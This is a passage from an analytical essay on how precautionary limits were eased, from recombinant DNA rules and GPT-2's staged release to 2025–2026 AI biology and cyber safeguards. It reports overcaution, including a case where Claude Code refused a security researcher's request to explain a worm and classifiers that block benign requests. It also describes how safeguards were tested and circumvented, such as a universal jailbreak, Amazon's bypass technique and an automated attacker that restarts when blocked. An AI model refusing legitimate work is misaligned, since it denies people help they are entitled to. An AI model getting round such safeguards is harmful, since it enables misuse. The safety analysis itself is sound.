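Some of the evidence was already available at Asilomar, where two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson wrote that one panel's report contained the relevant calculations, but that the debate moved too quickly for people to reflect on them. When Anderson asked which of the panel's members had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they admitted that they had probably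 all had too little experience. So part of the progress between 1975 and 1977 came from giving more attention to what specialists in infectious disease already knew.

Researchers at NIH, including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also tested the danger directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours, into laboratory strains of *E. coli* and the viruses that grow in them. The test was deliberately severe. If bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a mouse virus could not infect mice, then bacteria carrying a gene or two from some other species were unlikely to spread disease in that way.

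In one set of experiments, published in 1979, Chan and colleagues in this group used a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry the polyoma DNA. Some phages carried one copy and others two copies joined together. The double copy was the harder test because a cell can more easily recover a complete viral genome from it. The researchers tested both the phages and DNA extracted from them, in live mice and in mouse cells grown in the laboratory.

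Preparations with a single copy never caused an infection. Those with two copies were at least ten million times less infectious by injection than polyoma itself. No mice became infected when given the preparations by mouth. By this measure, the recombinant material was much less dangerous to handle than the natural virus, which scientists were already allowed to study.

The experiments used a mouse virus, so they could not show what happens when bacteria acquire a toxin gene or antibiotic resistance, which were also dangers raised in the 1974 letter. Viral DNA can also do harm without causing an infection. Light, Chowdhury and colleagues (1980), in *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half*, reported that a fragment containing half of polyoma's early genes could cause tumours. That fragment is too small to make a virus, so recombinant DNA that is not infectious may still be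 harmful, although it is much less likely to cause an epidemic.

The other evidence was the safety record of past experiments. Talbot wrote that by 1983, researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. Much of this work was done under containment, so the record was weaker evidence about the risks of uncontained work. But so many of the experiments used the K-12 strain that the record was good evidence about that strain.

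### Why the limits came down

NIH first eased its rules substantially in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. It lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the classes it considered least hazardous. It also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, the public could comment, and NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee would vote on it in an open meeting before an official decided. NIH adjusted the rules this way about every three months until August 1982, and over that period it exempted many more experiments and required less prior approval.

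*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* gives the usual explanation, that NIH relaxed the rules because people understood the risks better. The order of events partly supports this. The Falmouth consensus came before the first relaxation, but Chan and colleagues published their results after it, and NIH did not finish its formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979. The direct experiments can therefore help explain the later relaxations, but probably not the first one.

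Critics had a different explanation. Susan Wright's book *Molecular Politics* examines the role of academic scientists, the young biotechnology industry and growing political pressure for deregulation, and it discusses Falmouth and two similar meetings under the heading "The Politics of Risk Assessment". Money was certainly at stake. *Dealing With Experts*, an article by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, reported that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street, that General Electric held three patents, and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for others. The same group had sent an open letter to Asilomar, arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees this self-regulation, more than any of the meeting's rules, as its real legacy.

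These critics are right that the people judging the risk often wanted to do the research. Their interests could have made them too quick to accept reassuring evidence or affected which risks they studied. But this does not show that they were wrong about K-12, and the years of experience since are consistent with their conclusions at Falmouth.

Political pressure also worked in both directions. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that members of Congress and an activist health secretary may have slowed the revisions of the late 1970s. He thought a bigger problem was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear process for changing them, so any proposal to relax them could look like a violation. By early 1979, even Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, worried that the rules were being relaxed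 too slowly.

Pressure for deregulation grew in the early 1980s. Some of Asilomar's organisers then supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. NIH relaxed the rules further but kept the committee and the mandatory core. Most plausibly, evidence determined which limits officials could reasonably remove, and politics strongly influenced when they removed them.

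Walters estimated that the whole episode set the research back by two or three years at most. None of the feared hazards appeared, but Fredrickson argued that nobody should judge Asilomar by that outcome, which the participants could not have known. As in the worked example, waiting can be the right choice even when the danger turns out not to exist.

The committee lasted much longer than the strict rules. As bacterial experiments became routine, it turned to the use of recombinant DNA in human patients, where the risks were less familiar, and in the 1980s it began reviewing gene therapy proposals one by one. NIH formally replaced it only in December 2019. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, criticised the change as the loss of the body at the centre of American oversight.

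### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. It released the smallest and withheld the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened next.

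| Month in 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of OpenAI's report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

All four versions were open-weight, so OpenAI could not withdraw any of them after release. It planned to learn from each version before releasing a larger one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The approach was controversial from the start, although *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it years later. Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased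 model secure. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but someone leaked the parameters 12 days later.

OpenAI needed to know whether larger versions of GPT-2 were more persuasive. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with OpenAI, first showed people the most readable stories that the model had produced from the opening of a *New York Times* article. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the two larger versions. The larger versions' rate was statistically similar to that of real *Times* articles.

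A person had picked the best stories, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed advertisements and other clutter. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The sample was too small to show whether the last two scores really differed. This suggested that releasing the largest version would add little to what people could already do with the 774-million version, released in August.

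The study was less reassuring about GPT-2 in general. One story from the smallest version tested described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and a reader noticed that it made no sense. But many readers explained away mistakes because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine had written it.

Software did better than people at spotting the model's text. On text generated with no limits on word choice, OpenAI's simple detector was 88 per cent accurate for the smallest version of the model but 74 per cent for the largest. Its stronger detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest. These tests used equal amounts of human and machine text, which makes detection look more useful than it would be in practice. If one post in 100 were machine-written and a detector misjudged 5 per cent of each kind, then out of 10,000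 posts it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Users could also make detection harder by training the model further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its earlier detectors fell to 76 per cent.

OpenAI also looked for misuse of the model by monitoring websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Its staff found some discussion of misuse, mostly after the publicity in February, but this had declined by May. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill. Staff found no clear evidence that people were sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. However, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to use GPT-2 well. The public also did not yet have access to the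 largest version during this search, so the lack of misuse was only indirect evidence about what would happen after its release.

However, some evidence showed that GPT-2 could help with propaganda. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced text largely consistent with each ideology. But OpenAI had not found anyone using GPT-2 this way at scale.

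OpenAI chose these research partners, and its standard agreement required them to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, to avoid the risk that outside testers soften their findings to keep their access.

### Evidence, copies or both

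Solaiman and colleagues attributed the final release to minimal evidence of misuse, beneficial uses such as completing code and correcting grammar, and what OpenAI had learned from its partners. But other people were also reproducing the model. By June a student at the Technical University of Munich was planning to publish a copy, though he changed his mind after talking to researchers. In August two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

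The May release came before these copies, so they cannot explain it. By November, though, withholding the largest version could not prevent much, because people had been able to download something similar for about three months. OpenAI itself wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate its results. The evidence on misuse made the release seem safe and the copies made further delay less useful, but both emerged during the same few months, so we cannot tell whether either would have been enough on its own.

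Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know how quickly others would produce similar models. Finding out was also learning, but about the value of the restriction rather than the danger of the model.

Later models partly confirmed the original fear. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy-to-use public tool for producing text could let unskilled people misuse language models, and ChatGPT became such a tool in late 2022. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to several countries had used its models to write posts and comments, although it found little sign that they had reached large audiences. OpenAI had been right about how people would misuse language models, but GPT-2 was too weak and too awkward to use for the problem to appear in 2019.

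### The same organism, a different model

*E. coli* K-12 was essentially the same organism in 1982 as it had been at Asilomar, so an experiment from 1977 was still relevant five years later. Each new result added to what biologists knew about the strain, and when they modified it for containment, they made it weaker. New uses of recombinant DNA raised new questions, but researchers could ask them separately while routine work continued under lighter rules.

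OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2 became outdated much faster. About seven months after the final release, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Nobody could tell whether GPT-3 was safe from the finding that few people were misusing GPT-2. That finding is even less relevant to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which people compared with GPT-2 in 2026. Even among the four versions of GPT-2, what OpenAI learned about a smaller model did not fully apply to a larger one. A detector that OpenAI trained on the smallest version's text was 99 per cent accurate on that version but only 79 per cent accurate on the largest.

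## Biology safeguards adopted as a precaution, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic added extra biology safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent. Both decisions were precautionary. The companies could no longer rule out that their models could help a beginner make a biological weapon, though neither had shown that its model could. The argument for easing limits should apply here if it applies anywhere, because uncertainty was the stated reason for the limits and researchers soon began to reduce it.

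### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 combines safeguards against catastrophic misuse with security measures that make it harder to steal a model's parameters. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these measures before any of its models required them, because it expected that one soon might. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3, alongside Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under the lighter ASL-2.

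In Anthropic's main planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, which concerned help for people with basic technical training. It had ruled this out for earlier models, and it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

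The limits were narrow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses. Classifiers checked conversations as they happened, and slower, more powerful ones looked for jailbreaks afterwards. From the start, Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions. It paid a researcher $25,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, which it then patched.

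ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks for users such as gathering data from websites, was the first product that OpenAI classified as "High" in biology. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) explained that this classification means a product can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and called the decision precautionary.

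*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that ChatGPT Agent scored much like o3 on dangerous-capability tests, and BGR reported in June that OpenAI still placed o3 below High. OpenAI had mainly changed how it treated the remaining doubt. The same review points out that OpenAI was, for the first time, calling a system safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities.

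OpenAI would presumably need good evidence that the model could not meaningfully help a beginner before returning to lighter protection, and such evidence is hard to get. In June 2025, OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card extends the precaution to the next model, classifying its reasoning version as High and giving the same explanation almost word for word.

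### Testing beginners in a laboratory

Most of the evidence available in 2025 came from written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* rates the Virology Capabilities Test, which targets practical know-how, as much more informative about real risk than two other common question sets. But a model can do well on such tests and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

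Anthropic had tried its own laboratory study. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported no evidence of uplift, but noted that all participants had done surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A model has little room to improve results when the comparison group already does that well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a harder test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour class on using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers.

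The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker
- measuring RNA.

Hong and colleagues called the three middle tasks the core sequence. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study and advised on parts of its design, but had no authority over the design.

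Four people with AI models completed the core sequence, against five without. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected.

| Completion of the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed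 the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have made no difference or even hindered people slightly, but they are unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success by much more than 2.5.

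### How much a null result can exclude

The main result, 5.2 per cent against 6.6, rules out less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded with the internet alone, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. They put the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 per cent, at 73 per cent.

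Suppose again, as in the worked example, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that the trial wrongly finds an effect in 5 per cent of harmless models. If a dangerous model is one that triples a beginner's odds, finding no effect lowers the chance of danger to 3.1 per cent, just under the 4 per cent at which open release became the better choice. If a dangerous model is one that doubles those odds, the chance falls only to 7 per cent, so the limit should stay.

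Whether doubling a beginner's odds would be dangerous depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do, and the trial could not measure either. Outside the trial, a beginner, perhaps with a model's help, would also have to obtain the materials and equipment that Hong and colleagues supplied, do the full version of the parts of the work they simplified, and combine the tasks into one project, which they did not ask anyone to do.

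Still, the trial was much better evidence than either company had in 2025. It makes it unlikely that the models of that summer had a very large effect on beginners, at least as those beginners used them. If Opus 4 had remained the strongest model available, the trial would have been a reasonable argument for reviewing its protections. But Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and Anthropic announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April.

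### Whether the reassurance carries over

Some of the difficulty in the trial came from the laboratory work, and a stronger model does not remove that difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

The models also held people back in the DNA task, because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Growing cells was easier than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task that depends on manual skill. Better models may therefore help with some of the work that stopped people in 2025. Hong and colleagues noted that newer AI systems specialised in biology already made fewer such mistakes, and warned against treating the study's results as a worst-case estimate.

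*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a clear rise in scores on written biology tests across successive generations of models. The tasks range from solving laboratory problems to writing code that operates machines. Some newer models score below older ones, which SecureBio attributes to safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. Models can now also work through long tasks with specialised software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a model combined with such software may have abilities that go unnoticed when each is tested separately.

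The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about how beginners would perform with 2026 models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial using these models. The Mythos Preview trial described earlier is not comparable, because it tested only written plans by people with doctoral-level training.

### From beginners to experts

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's system card, defines them roughly as follows. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns the production of novel weapons.

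According to the notes, Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic then concluded that its successor, Mythos 5, met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections for both, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. Anthropic drew the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. More than a year after Opus 4, treating CB-1 as reached was still partly a precaution. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the June system card in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

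Anthropic had meanwhile become more worried about people with expertise and money. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company reported assessments showing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. It cited US intelligence findings that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could accelerate.

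In a September 2026 report, Anthropic said that Opus 4 and other models from 2025 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" for its current models (quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, 2026). The safeguards on the 2025 models had mostly aimed to stop beginners from recreating known weapons.

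A trial of beginners therefore cannot settle whether the 2026 limits are justified, even if its results hold for newer models. Hong and colleagues suggested that experts may get more from a model than beginners do, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. The beginners' trouble with the models is thus weak evidence that a trained team would get little help from them.

The evidence for Anthropic's newer judgements is less public than the trial and harder to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of the model relied largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had let outside groups review a near-final version for some other risks, but it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers also wanted Anthropic to justify how much computing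 power it gave the model during tests, or show how scores change with more computing power.

gentic.news thinks the thresholds themselves lean towards finding that a model is safe. If a company needs strong evidence to declare a threshold crossed, then missing or ambiguous evidence counts as "not crossed". It suggests adding intermediate warning levels. In this case the problem did limited damage, because Anthropic introduced protections for CB-2 anyway, but a company that was less cautious could use the same ambiguity to avoid them.

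*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay from June 2026, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that the company makes strong claims about biological risk with poor public evidence of what its models can do, and warns that governments may respond with rules that slow the search for new treatments. The Hong trial partly supports this criticism for beginners using 2025 models. For experts and 2026 models, there is too little public evidence to show which side is right, and an independent assessment would help both sides.

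### What attempted misuse revealed

Anthropic has also learned from watching its users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involved biology, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), and the work in them could have supported weapons development, though the users may not all have intended that.

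One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher continued with weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was limited and consisted mostly of data analysis and study design. The case is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but little evidence of how much the stronger models would have helped.

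Another case involved a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but Anthropic was concerned because the application presented researchers linked to a military institute as civilians. Its classifier blocked the request in May 2026. The users had reached Claude through an outside platform that automatically sent rejected requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator later returned under new identities.

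These cases show why experts are harder to restrict than beginners. A legitimate virologist and a dangerous one may ask nearly the same questions. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier that targets only the most obviously dangerous requests, as classifiers did in 2025, would miss much of what now concerns Anthropic.

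### From a near-total block to vetted access

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would stop many harmless ones. It did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it for other uses first.

The August update made the classifier much less restrictive. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained it on new examples. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could get more help with understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and learning biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

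The 85 per cent figure measures neither the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks (its false-positive rate) nor the share of dangerous requests that it now misses. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" allows for exceptions. An outsider would need the miss rates before and after the update to judge whether it made the model easier to misuse.

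Anthropic eased the limit because it had learned to sort requests better. It had not lowered its estimate of the danger, and in the same announcement it said Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists could not yet use it for research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledged.

Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, a form of trusted access, to let vetted life scientists use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the verification programme was still by invitation only, and the model kept the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 Mythos 5.1 biology access*. Researchers could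 apply by the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November.

OpenAI had done something similar. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checks that include a review of their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Access programmes of this kind may become more important as the abilities spread to ordinary models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 per cent on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Protein design is mostly useful for medicine, and one test is weak evidence about weapons. But if Opus, the cheaper model, can do the same work, limiting access to the Mythos line alone will not contain the ability.

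Some outside experts want to rely entirely on vetting. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have AI tools this capable in biology (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). If the vetting is good, this would protect against misuse by experts better than a narrow classifier does.

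Anthropic's own record shows how vetting can fail. The company introduced its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the contractors who rated its models' answers. The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking this traffic also turned off logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled people that CB-1 describes.

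## Anthropic's Mythos-class models: from a closed group to general sale

Anthropic set its biology limits mostly because it was uncertain about the risk, but it first restricted Mythos Preview because of a cybersecurity danger it had observed. In April 2026 only about 50 organisations could use the model. By November anyone could buy a version with safeguards, and security teams could apply for one with fewer. The models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws during those seven months, so reassuring findings about the capability can't explain why Anthropic eased the limits.

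### The evidence behind the first limit

Before announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic spent several weeks using it to search widely used software for flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a video program, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

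The change was larger in writing exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of a flaw, than in finding flaws. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quoted these figures and thought the caution was justified. He also cited people outside Anthropic, the maintainers of Linux and of curl, a tool for transferring data, who had reported that AI-written bug reports, until recently mostly rubbish, were now often good.

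The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance alone could explain the improvement. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports the Institute's caveat that real systems often have additional protections. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could take over a poorly defended network by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one.

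Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It hoped to offer other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it planned to test them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not say how well the safeguards had to work, and it did not make wider release depend on how many flaws people had fixed.

### How access widened

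Anthropic soon began the trial on an Opus model. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with classifiers that scanned requests in real time. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fable 5 followed a week later.

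| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale, and Glasswing partners can use Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5, without prompting it directly |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 goes on general sale, and vetted partners can use Mythos 5.1 |
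| 6 October | Security teams and individuals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 goes on general sale, and approved applicants can use Mythos 5.2 |

Apart from the suspension that the US government caused in June, every change widened access. The August change was unusual because it did not let the new users prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct prompting carries the greatest risk, because users can try to steer the model towards an attack. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and a person has to approve each repair. They get much of the defensive benefit without being able to ask for an exploit.

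The October change replaced invitations with applications. The Cyber Verification Program had previously given approved users fewer blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. As Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes it, the programme now includes the Mythos models and has three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
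- **Red Team Access** covers writing exploits and authorised attempts to break into systems. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as testers' professional certificates, and each can have up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with the owner's permission. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Glasswing members moved to this level.

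Anthropic prohibits some activities at every access level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also asks organisations to confirm that they have certain security controls, which are stricter at higher levels. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires logins that resist phishing and no longer allows long-lived access keys. A model that was limited to about 50 organisations in April is now open to applications from independent bug hunters, but only for defensive work.

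### How the classifiers sort requests

The general release depended on classifiers that could separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests into three groups. Benign requests, such as most ordinary programming, are clearly safe. Harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, are clearly dangerous. Ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities in a piece of code, could serve a safe or a dangerous purpose. Fable's classifiers block both the ambiguous and the harmful requests.

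They also block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Classifiers make mistakes, especially near the boundary between dangerous and harmless requests, so blocking more requests on the harmless side means that fewer dangerous ones get through by accident.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks. In a minor jailbreak, a user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the request falls inside the margin and was very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing. No margin would help much against a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the end of June that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far were minor.

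A large margin is easier to accept because blocked users still get an answer. At launch, they saw a notice in Fable that Opus 4.8 was answering instead, and Axios reported that Opus 4.8 could not complete the high-risk requests. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier therefore gets a somewhat worse answer. A security researcher can lose more. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain how a worm was stealing people's login details. The tool refused to give the explanation, which could help someone stop the worm or copy it.

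Anthropic can reduce false alarms by moving the boundary back towards the harmful requests, but this lets more of those requests through. Alternatively, it can retrain the classifier on examples of its past mistakes, so that it better separates harmful requests from harmless ones and needs a smaller margin. Only retraining, which Anthropic used for biology in August, draws on what the company has learned.

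New information can also widen the margin. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### False alarms and missed attacks

By November false alarms seemed to be falling. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. But, as with the August biology update, Anthropic does not appear to have published the false-positive or miss rates. The figure from Fable 5's launch, under 5 per cent of sessions, includes all blocks, whether or not they were justified.

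Suppose that 10 sessions in 100,000 are malicious and that the classifiers flag 5,000 sessions. At least 4,990 of the flagged sessions are then harmless. If an update cuts flagged sessions by 55 per cent, to 2,250, the total would look almost the same whether the new classifiers still catch all ten malicious sessions or miss five. A fall in blocks is good evidence that users see fewer false alarms, but almost no evidence about missed attacks.

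The evidence on missed attacks comes from tests, most run by Anthropic itself. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, but those tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using jailbreaks from a set of 30 publicly known ones, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to complete a short hacking task over 400 conversation turns, restarting or going back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex tasks.

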